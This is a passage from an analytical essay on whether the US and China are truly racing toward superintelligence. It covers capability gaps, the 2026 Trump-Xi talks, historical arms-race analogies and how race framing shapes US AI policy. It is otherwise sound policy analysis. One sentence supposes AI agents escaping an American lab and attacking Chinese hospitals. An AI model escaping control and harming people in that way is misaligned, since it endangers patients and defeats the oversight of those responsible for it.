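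This is the best reply race advocates have. A country that leads its rival does have more room for caution than one that is level with it, but it may not use that room. In September 2026, Amodei asked companies in democracies to use part of their lead for safety, and Trump replied that he wanted to keep the lead. The blog post *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, which checks Aschenbrenner's forecasts, finds him more convincing on computing and energy than on politics, and notes that Washington has loosened export controls where he expected it to tighten security. Aschenbrenner's plan depends on politicians racing as hard as they can and then stopping at the right moment.

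Another weakness of the proposed deal is that China would have to believe a promise of non-interference from a country that could break it with almost no consequences. If Chinese leaders could trust that promise, they could more easily trust an earlier agreement, backed by inspections and made while they could still punish a breach. They could also attack before the American lead became final, and Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for first strikes to be "tremendous". They would therefore have an alternative to the deal, though he might answer that by then they would not.

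## Is China racing, and would it stop if others did?

Aschenbrenner, like everyone else outside Beijing, had to guess what Chinese leaders want. People who argue about whether China is racing also tend to treat three claims as one. The first is that China builds very good AI, which hardly anyone doubts now. The second, that its government is trying to reach superintelligence first and use it to gain lasting power over other countries, is much less clear. The third is that it would refuse a limit that inspectors could check. This doesn't follow from the second, because a government that wants to win a race may still prefer to call it off if it expects to lose.

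The race argument depends on China's ambition and its refusal to accept limits. Much of the evidence offered for it, such as the test scores of Chinese models, shows only that China is good at building AI. That skill doesn't establish ambition, just as South Korea's skill at building ships doesn't establish that it wants to control the seas.

### Signs that China is not racing to superintelligence

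Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI governance at Cambridge, examined American talk of a race in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). Rendall and colleagues quote his conclusion that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He doubts that China is trying to secure a permanent advantage. But in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he calls it plausible that the leading country could at some point do so.

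The claim that China is racing America could be true even if only Americans make it, so China's conduct matters more than the claim's origin. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the controls on technology that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They add that China does not talk or act, at least in public, as if it were trying to beat America to superintelligence. Chinese companies also let anyone download some of their best models. That would be odd if they expected AI to be a weapon that decides the world's future, though Leavy thinks giving models away is how China could win.

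Colin Kahl, a senior Pentagon official under President Biden, argued in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, January 2026) that the United States and China are following different paths and that neither can truly dominate the technology. Kahl and Mitre had earlier counted at least five races between the two countries in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, including races to invent new AI, get armed forces to use it, spread it through the economy and supply it to the rest of the world. A country can lead in one race and trail in another, so calling China "ahead" or "behind" means little without specifying which race.

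Chinese policy documents mostly concern the spread of AI through the economy. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70 per cent uptake of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It sets no target for superintelligence. Nicholas Bequelin, a China specialist at Yale, gives some reasons for this emphasis in The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns*. China's output per person is about a sixth of America's, it has far less computing power and smaller capital markets, and it needs growth soon. *Tongyong*, the Chinese word for "general" in "artificial general intelligence", also suggests something in wide use.

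China may be concentrating on cheap, useful AI partly because it lacks chips. If so, it might behave differently once it has them.

### Signs that it is

Several Chinese companies say they want to build AGI. Amadori and colleagues note that Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, has called it the company's primary objective. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. The government's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

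In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China also promised the AI industry at least a trillion yuan, about $140 billion, over five years. The third round of the national chip fund, in 2024, raised 344 billion yuan, slightly more than the first two rounds together. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled" races under way, between a handful of companies and between the two superpowers.

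None of this shows what the Chinese government is aiming for. A bank that finances the whole AI industry pays for factory robots as well as frontier models, and chips go into phones and missiles. Company heads don't speak for the state either. Bequelin points out that Chinese entrepreneurs are "outside the system" and depend on officials for licences and credit. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, stayed out of public view for about five years after the authorities halted the share sale of the company's financial affiliate in 2020. A government that can do this could probably make Alibaba stop training a model, and it could also take the model over.

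Other evidence fits either view. In 2025 Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. This suggests that China was not in a desperate hurry, but it may have accepted slower progress so that America could not cut it off later, as a country preparing for a long race would. *The real AI threat isn’t China, it’s accelerationism* (Hyams, 2026) reports that China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, argued in September 2026 that AI threatened the Party's rule and needed more control. Someone with that fear might want to restrict powerful AI, or might want the Party to own the most powerful AI.

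On balance, the Chinese government seems more likely to be seeking strong AI and independence from American suppliers than betting everything on superintelligence. This is a weak conclusion. Officials who were secretly racing would not announce it, so their silence is little evidence that they aren't. Much of the evidence also dates from 2025 or earlier, and Chinese leaders may have privately changed their minds after seeing what AI could do in 2026.

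### How far behind China is

China's ability to build advanced AI is easier to measure than its aims, but the result depends on the measure. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts how many days open-weight models took to match scores that closed models had already reached. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, while Ergo, an American open-weight model from Amazon, was 177 days behind.

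A Mozilla report put China's open-weight models four months behind overall, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, found a bigger gap in cybersecurity, a dangerous skill on which open-weight models may do worse than on general tests.

The gap in points varies more than the gap in days. Before Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, the best open-weight model was 12 points behind the best closed one on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to She Zongming's commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* [After two quiet months for Chinese models, has Kimi K3.1 Pro saved face?] (2026). On 23 October, Kimi scored 55, three points behind the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026). By early December,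 EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the gap at 11 to 12 points again. A measurement taken only in late October would therefore have made the race look very close.

The measured gap between leaders and followers also depends on the choice of tests. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one fixed set of tests for models of every period, because each test reflects the time in which it was made. For example, once a test becomes easy, leaders and followers both get nearly full marks and the gap between them seems to disappear.

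All these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only roughly the same as comparing China with America. They also cover only released models, and either side may have better unreleased ones.

The gap in computing power looks much wider. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports figures from a United Nations scientific panel that give America roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. Hyams cites an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese companies own about 5 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The two figures for China can both be right, because the first covers only the largest machines and the second counts chips by who owns them.

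Chinese companies may have stayed so close to American ones with so few chips partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. Hyams, a former company head who sits on the board of a group that campaigns for AI rules, says much of China's progress comes from distillation. He concludes that China would probably slow down if America did, because it would have less to learn from. Moonshot denies copying and credits its own designs for the performance of its earlier model, Kimi K3. She Zongming adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared after American companies had strengthened their defences against distillation. That shows Chinese companies can still make progress with less access to American models, but not how fast they would progress with no newer ones to learn from.

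Amodei proposes that democracies slow down by no more than their lead, so the size of the lead limits how long they could pause. A 93-day lead would allow a pause of about three months, and a seven-month lead more than twice that. But even if China had caught up completely, that would not show that it wanted to win or would refuse to stop.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

Talks between the US and Chinese governments are better evidence of what China might accept. At the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi Jinping said that people must keep AI "always under human control", according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). Trump had already posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", which the newspaper interpreted as opposition to new restrictions.

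Two days later the governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, though their accounts differ slightly. *Urgent* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes an exchange of views on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that the White House also said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Xinhua's report uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups might stop disputes from escalating.

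An incident channel between the American and Chinese governments could make an accidental war less likely, though it would not slow AI development. If AI agents escaped from an American laboratory and began attacking Chinese hospitals, an American official could use the channel to tell Beijing that nobody had ordered the attack.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China just before the meeting. On the day of the meeting, Trump spoke out against global regulation of AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety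 Coordination* (2026).

The most specific promise came from the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said in a television interview that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no such agreement in the written statements that followed the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither side has explained how the agreement would work. Two years earlier, when Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, the White House published the commitment in its account of the meeting.

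None of these announcements limits how capable AI may become or provides for inspections of data centres. Neither government has publicly offered the other such a limit, so nobody knows whether China would refuse one. The talks give more evidence of reluctance in Washington, where the president openly opposes global rules, than in Beijing. But Xi gives up very little by calling for human control, which the Party wants anyway, and China gains influence by presenting itself as the responsible power. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries have signed up to China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization.

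Whether China would stop would probably depend on the kind of limit. Suppose the best American model scores 100 on some scale and the best Chinese model scores 90. A treaty that capped both countries at 100 would let China catch up, and Chinese leaders might well welcome it. If the treaty instead froze both countries at their current levels, it would make the American lead permanent, and Chinese leaders might reject it even if they were terrified of superintelligence. They would also have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, which would be hard for such a secretive government.

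### How belief in a race can create one

China's aims may also change in response to America's. Rendall and colleagues warn that even if China is not racing now, it may feel forced to if the idea of a race takes hold. Suppose American officials believe that China is racing and restrict its access to chips. Chinese officials, who know little more about American intentions than Americans know about theirs, conclude that America wants permanent superiority. They spend more on chips, keep more research secret and take superintelligence more seriously. American officials then see this as confirmation that China was racing all along. This can happen even if nobody lies and both sides respond sensibly to what they see.

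Parts of this have already happened. The Biden administration began imposing broad controls on chip exports in October 2022, and its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said America needed "as large a lead as possible". Bequelin says Chinese people celebrated DeepSeek's success two years later as proof that containment had failed.

He also gives an older example, the Gulf War of 1991, in which America's display of strength helped to produce a stronger rival. Chinese leaders drew the same lesson from the war as Aschenbrenner did, and ordered their armed forces to prepare for high-tech war. Later evidence of American spying pushed China further towards technological independence, including its own satellite navigation system.

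This makes China's behaviour hard to interpret. If it builds more chip factories after the Americans restrict exports, it may be reacting to the restrictions, or it may have wanted the factories anyway. But China created its national chip fund in 2014 and published its AI plan in 2017, years before the broad export controls. The controls therefore did not create its ambition to be strong in AI, though they may have made it more urgent. American signals have also been mixed, since the Trump administration has allowed Nvidia to sell China its fairly advanced H200 chips under certain conditions.

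Better intelligence about China's progress could interrupt this process. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends that any American government project to build AGI monitor that progress closely, for example by tracking data centres' electricity use and chip smuggling. It warns that leaders who wrongly believe they are in a race may take catastrophic risks, and says Western observers have overestimated Chinese AI in the past. Observers can also underestimate it, as DeepSeek's sudden success showed.

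### Three earlier fears about a rival

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms could be split. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt the following August that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs, and mentioned signs of German interest. Germany started a uranium project, but in 1942 its leaders decided a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war and left their physicists with a small reactor programme. The Americans did not know this. They spent about $2 billion on the Manhattan Project, which employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

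In November 1944, Allied investigators found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near building an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but nearly everyone else stayed. The United States used the bomb on Japan in August 1945, three months after Germany surrendered. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, but the project no longer depended on that fear by the time anyone could show it was wrong.

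After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, American intelligence predicted that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the fear by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages, and John F. Kennedy campaigned in 1960 on the "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead. After satellite photographs showed that the prediction was far too high, American analysts cut their estimate in September 1961 to between 10 and 25 missiles. The true number was about four.

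The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles anyway. By 1972 the Soviet Union had around 1,500 intercontinental missiles, more than America. The American build-up was surely one reason, though the Soviet Union had others, including its humiliation in the Cuban crisis of 1962.

Fear of a cheating rival can also be justified. President Nixon ended America's biological weapons programme in November 1969, and in 1972 both superpowers signed a treaty that banned such weapons but had no system of inspections. The Soviet Union instead secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, described the programme after defecting to Britain in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992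 that it had existed.

The three cases show how much an arms agreement depends on verification, though they are too few to estimate how likely China is to cheat. Satellites could count missiles, but from outside, a factory that grew anthrax looked much like one that made vaccines. AI shares something with both, because a satellite can find a huge data centre but cannot show what the chips inside are doing.

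The damage from undetected cheating also depends on what other defences the honest side has. The United States faced the Soviet programme for about twenty years without being attacked, partly because it still had nuclear weapons as a deterrent. If Aschenbrenner is right that superintelligence could defeat even nuclear weapons, a country that held back while its rival cheated would have no comparable deterrent.

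## How the arguments affect who decides on AI's pace and direction

A government has to set its AI policy long before it can be sure what its rivals want. If its leaders assume they are in a race, that assumption affects who makes decisions about AI and which reasons count, even if it turns out to be false.

### How a race narrows the choices

Suppose a member of Congress proposes that outside testers examine every new frontier model for two months before its release. Normally people would ask what the testers might find, what would be lost by waiting, and perhaps whether anybody needs the model. If everyone already accepts that the country must win a race, they treat the aim as settled and judge the proposal mainly by whether it would slow anyone down. They ask how soon a more powerful model will be ready instead of whether to build it and what to build it for.

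The race argument also changes who seems qualified to decide how fast AI should be built. Company heads know how fast their engineers can work, and security officials read the secret reports about the rival. A member of Congress who wants two months of testing has to convince them that it wouldn't reduce the country's lead at all, which she can hardly do, without anyone first having to show that two months of lead would be worth anything.

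This burden grows with the value placed on winning. Let H be the harm that the testing rule prevents on average, x the amount by which it lowers the chance of winning, and V the value of winning. The rule is worth having if H > xV. To use invented figures, if x is one in a thousand and V is $1 trillion, the rule costs $1 billion, so it is worth having if it prevents $2 billion of harm. But if winning is worth more than everything else put together, no ordinary benefit can outweigh even a tiny x. Bessent, the Treasury secretary, took roughly this view a few days before Amodei called for a slowdown. ChinaTechNews' *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) quotes him as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter". This reasoning fails if an AI disaster could be as bad as losing, because H then has no limit either, and the decision depends on how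 likely each outcome is.

Treating AI development as a race removes both its pace and its direction from discussion, but in different ways. It settles the pace directly, because the right speed becomes whatever keeps the country ahead, and any speed citizens might prefer for other reasons counts as too slow.

AI's direction includes which uses and research get support, and who benefits. People can still discuss these questions during a race, but money and attention go to whatever seems to help the country win. In the same way, a newspaper editor who only wants to beat a rival will print stories sooner, but will also stop covering the ones the rival isn't chasing. People with other goals learn to present them as ways to help win. Talking about "America" winning or losing as a whole also makes it easy to forget that an Nvidia shareholder and a call-centre worker may have very different stakes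 in the result.

### The AI Action Plan of July 2025

In early 2025 the White House asked the public for advice on AI policy and received more than 10,000 comments. According to R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China*, the White House wanted to know which actions were "needed to sustain and enhance America's AI dominance". Commenters could write whatever they liked, but the government had already chosen the aim.

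The plan appeared in July. In a passage from its introduction quoted by The Hill, several senior officials compare the contest to the space race. The newspaper adds that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the importance of winning, so this view was not unusual in Washington.

The plan's main text, reproduced in the policy database AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), deals with pace mostly by opposing regulation. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". Federal agencies that fund AI were to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" before awarding it money. Officials were also to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, had begun under President Biden, to see whether they burdened AI companies too much.

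The government tried to steer AI's direction rather than leave it to the market. It wanted to promote open-weight models for their "geostrategic value" and to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from the official guidance on managing AI risks. It also wanted a "try-first" culture in industries that were slow to adopt AI, such as healthcare, where it listed distrust of the technology as an obstacle. Schelsky similarly treated fear as one more problem for specialists. But a nurse may distrust an AI system because of a fault they have noticed, and a hospital may have good reason to delay adoption.

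The plan also promises retraining for workers who lose their jobs to AI. Retraining could be valuable in helping them adapt to the change. But the plan barely addresses whether the government should encourage machines that replace workers or machines that assist them, which other people might consider the more important choice.

Other parts of the plan fit the depoliticisation claim less well. They state that experts often cannot explain why a model produced a particular answer, and recommend research into understanding and controlling AI. States keep the right to pass "prudent laws that are not unduly restrictive to innovation". The plan therefore includes safety, but the main reason it gives for this research is that it would let the country use AI more fully for national security. A researcher who wants to prevent a disaster and a general who wants a reliable weapon may support the same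 programme for a while, but they will disagree once the research shows that a system is too dangerous to use.

### The order against state AI laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted to stop states regulating AI for ten years. The Senate removed the provision in July by 99 votes to 1, and another attempt later in the year also failed. Workplace Privacy Report notes that Trump's executive order of 11 December followed these defeats. With it, he was trying to achieve much of what Congress had declined to enact.

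The executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) begins by describing a race "for supremacy" against adversaries. It says that to win, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation", and that state laws stand in the way. It therefore told the attorney general to set up a task force whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the commerce secretary to list the "onerous" ones, and states with laws on the list were to lose some federal money for broadband. Other agencies were to consider attaching similar conditions to their grants.

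The order let officials list any state law they judged onerous and in conflict with a policy of AI dominance through minimal regulation. They did not have to show that the law had reduced America's lead. Because the order set no threshold for how burdensome a law had to be, a state could not defend its law by showing that compliance took a company two days a year.

The order also gives reasons unrelated to China. Complying with fifty different sets of rules would be expensive for a small company even without foreign competitors, and whether one state may regulate business in another is an old constitutional question. These reasons could justify a single national law, whether strict or lenient, but the argument for making it lenient comes from the race.

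At the signing, Trump told reporters that "there's only going to be one winner" and that Chinese companies had a single place to go for government approval (ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025)). He also said that "China is unified because they have one vote", meaning Xi's, and that the American system was good if it was "smart" (Washington Examiner's *Trump signs executive order limiting state regulation of AI*). He was thus using a rival's dictatorship as a reason for American states to make fewer decisions about AI. But Trump did not want to require federal approval either. In June 2026 he signed another order, and the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* stresses that the order authorises no compulsory licence or clearance for AI models. Developers may choose to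 give the government early access, and officials are to develop classified tests of what the models can do in cyberattacks. Classifying such tests may be sensible, but it leaves voters dependent on what officials and companies choose to tell them.

### Washington's answer to the calls for a slowdown

By September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were among those asking for limits. Trump said guardrails were possible but argued that winning would help to deal with the risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On this view, evidence of danger is no reason to slow down and may even be a reason to hurry. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he also called the companies' concerns "a hoax" and wrote that the safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

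Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, took the danger more seriously. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", but thought losing the edge over China would threaten national security. His next step was to get industry leaders to "work this out together in the same room". By 15 September he was saying that a moratorium would give up that edge and that AI companies could regulate themselves. (Qi (2026) relays this from a Reuters report in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times.) As reported, his claim about a moratorium covers a one-week pause as well as a ten-year one, though a one-week pause would reduce America's lead very little.

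Johnson's position shows most of how the race argument affects who decides. He accepted that there was a problem, ruled out one remedy because of China, and left the rest to the companies. The House he leads could have held hearings on how long a pause America could risk. Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, did call for "decisive action now so that we can slow down", and criticised Republicans for letting members go home for the rest of the month. But neither man proposed concrete steps.

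Bessent's position shifted. He wanted developers held accountable for what they made, while staying ahead of China. *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that he was willing to discuss shared dangers with the Chinese government. By early October, according to *Treasury Secretary Bessent Seeks To Calm AI Concerns* (International Business Times, 2026), he was criticising "alarmism" but accepted that safe development and more cooperation with China were desirable. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that nothing else matters if China gets ahead. He may have changed his mind, or he may never have meant the remark literally.

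David Sacks undermined the race argument after warning that slowing down lets adversaries catch up. Garekar quotes him telling companies frightened by their own unreleased models that he supported a decision to be responsible, and that they should "stop pretending" they needed anyone's permission. If companies can slow down whenever they like, their speed is a choice, and a government that believes slowing down would hand victory to China should not leave that choice to them.

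The government has also stopped frontier models itself. Garekar reports that in June 2026 it banned two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. It had to use export-control law because there was no AI safety law. The administration evidently considered that delay acceptable.

### What the White House Accord asks of companies

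The main American developers and Nvidia signed a safety accord, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, on 29 September. Basu describes a one-page document that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the companies also promised internal controls.

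Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* reports that it creates no legally binding rules, so a company that ignores its auditors breaks a promise but not the law. A constitution normally limits those who hold power and gives other people a way to enforce the limits, while this accord was closer to a set of rules that its members had agreed to follow.

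The commitments could still be useful. An outside evaluator may find a flaw that the developer's staff missed, and a board member who has read the evaluator's report will find it harder to claim ignorance after an accident. But the commitments concern how carefully companies develop AI, and they let the companies decide how fast to develop it. Basu summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing.

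The signatories disagreed about what they had signed. Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility". The text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. The accord is still mainly a set of promises by six companies, but if Congress wrote the audits into law and gave a regulator the power to act on them, the accord would have returned part of the decision to elected representatives.

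### How companies promoted the race story

American technology companies were citing China to argue against regulation long before September 2026. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the practice to 2017, when Sam Altman reportedly told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting facial recognition would make America fall behind Chinese competitors.

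As the AI industry grew, its companies and investors cited competition with China more often to influence policy. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test powerful models for safety. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website with a warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". When the White House asked for comments on its action plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and linked it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund that raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

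The article is good evidence that companies used the race story and that it suited them. It is weaker evidence that the story changed what governments did, because it collects examples of people talking about China without comparing them with lobbying that never mentioned it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, but his stated reason was that the bill covered models by their size and cost rather than by how risky their uses were. The article also draws on a forthcoming paper by its author, Ó hÉigeartaigh and others, so it does not independently confirm Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that Americans largely constructed the race. To its credit, it discloses that Transformer's main funder also funded organisations that shaped Biden's policy on China.

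The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, found the same argument in policy debates over competition law, privacy and public subsidies. In 2021, for example, a lobby group whose members included Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook claimed that bills to limit the power of large platforms would threaten national security. Twelve former defence officials then made a similar claim in a letter to Congress. Politico found that all twelve had ties to organizations funded by or otherwise linked to technology companies.

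AI Now also reports a case in which the argument failed. In his 2021 order on competition, Biden rejected the idea that America needed domestic monopolies to counter foreign ones, and called for more competition at home. China was enforcing competition law against Alibaba and Tencent at the time, which weakens the claim that America must protect its giants because China protects its own.

People have used the race to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic wants tight controls on chip exports so that China falls behind, while Nvidia says America wins by selling its technology to the world. Both accept that America should win. Since that premise can support either selling chips or withholding them, it makes neither policy necessary, and somebody still has to choose. But because the debate is about which policy helps America win, people who object to both for other reasons will struggle to be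 heard.

### Whether dropping rules wins anything

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, gives the most detailed account of how the race is used as an argument against regulation. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win. He argues that the language of national security turns choices with several reasonable answers into "binary questions of national survival". His evidence consists of speeches, hearings and company submissions, including one in which Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid AI deployment, so not only companies that played down the dangers used such language.

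Abiri argues that the belief makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, rules slow companies down considerably, and the extra speed makes the country safer overall. He questions the first condition, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. An official could reply that the shrinking gap is a reason for America to hurry. The figure gives reason to doubt that a lead would be permanent, but less reason to stop fearing second place.

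He is less persuasive about the second condition. Much of the research he cites concerns environmental rules, which seem to have small effects on competitiveness and sometimes lead companies to invent cleaner products. A car maker can keep selling cars while it spends several years redesigning an engine, but a rule that delayed a frontier model by three months could use up a 93-day lead. Rules on reporting accidents or protecting children's data, however, might hardly delay a model's training, and the race argument gives no reason to drop them.

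On the third condition, Abiri argues that deregulation makes everyone less safe, because a country that abandons its safeguards gives its rivals a reason to do the same. He finds a milder form of this pattern in China, which in 2023 dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept security assessments and political controls on their output. China stayed close behind America while regulating its companies more heavily in some respects. This weakens the claim that only lightly regulated companies can compete, though the comparison is rough because censorship and safety testing are different burdens.

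### A study of three manifestos

Abiri's article is a legal argument and does not measure how much the race story influences anyone. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) approaches the question by comparing how texts from three camps describe the future, society, science and people's power to change events. People who fear extinction are represented by a statement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), those who want to speed up AI by a manifesto from the investor Marc Andreessen, and critics of AI's present harms by the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR).

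They conclude that each of the three texts presents AI's course as nearly fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. They then find similar assumptions in the policies of several governments, including America's, which treat technical progress as inevitable and essential to national power.

The study examines only one text for each camp and uses the word "deterministic" too loosely. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist, because the warning is meant to change what happens. DAIR explicitly says that people can refuse to build harmful technology, which is nearly the opposite of determinism. The study's more useful finding is that each camp offers a single way out, which can exclude other options even when the warning is correct.

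Oldenburg and Papyshev say that they do not know how such ideas reach policymakers, and suggest interviews to find out. Without such evidence, the Trump administration's general wish for less regulation remains a possible and simpler explanation for its AI policy. Its action plan builds on an earlier order to cut rules across the whole government. Some officials might have opposed AI laws even if China had no AI companies, and may be using the race to justify a policy they already preferred.

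### What Americans say they want

In October 2026 the polling centre AP-NORC published a survey titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 9 per cent preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules.

Federal policy is closer to the view of the 9 per cent than to that of the 80 per cent, but the race argument may not be the reason. Governments ignore majorities for many reasons, and people may care more about rents or hospitals when they vote. People can also prefer slower development without being willing to let China take the lead, so someone could consistently tell a pollster that AI is moving too fast and that America must stay ahead.

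Survey experiments can test whether the race argument changes people's minds. In 2018 the political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe told about 2,000 Americans that experts believed an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some then read that America must stay ahead, others read about either the dangers of an arms race or humanity's common interests, and a control group read nothing more. The researchers asked everyone about investing more in military AI and about cooperating with China.

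People tended to agree weakly with both. The message about staying ahead had little effect on their answers, while the message about the dangers reduced support for military investment. This suggests that hearing about a race does not automatically make people want to speed up. But even the control group had read about the arms race, so the experiment cannot show the effect of mentioning China alone. It also did not cover domestic regulation, and it took place four years before ChatGPT. A better test today would be to ask one group whether they support two months of safety testing, and to ask another group the same question after telling them that China requires no such delay.

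### How much choice remains

The American race to build advanced AI was a political decision, though its supporters now describe it as a necessity. Americans elected the government that chose to race. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. A new president could reverse the policy just as quickly. Voters had many other reasons to choose Trump, but that is true of every policy a winning candidate brings in.

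National security is also a legitimate aim, and a government that ignored a hostile country's weapons would be failing its citizens. In wartime, people often accept that some choices must wait, but wars usually end, and it is unclear when this race would. For Aschenbrenner, winning means being first to superintelligence. Transformer quotes Sacks as saying it means a world that "runs on the American technology stack", and the introduction to the action plan refers to having the largest AI ecosystem. A country could have the largest ecosystem for fifty years and still fear losing that lead. If nobody says what would count as winning, people may never get to make the choices they put off for the sake of the race.

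The strongest objection is that legislatures and courts kept acting. California passed a law in September 2025 that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's governor signed a similar law in December, days after Trump's order. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the White House was still only proposing that Congress do so in July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). State lawmakers have also been introducing limits on data centres at a record pace. Pennsylvania's governor now requires data-centre developers who want state permits to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment, and to get local approval first.

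Courts have not treated the AI race as a decisive argument either. In 2025 a federal judge held that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but had no right to build a permanent library from pirated copies. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the case.

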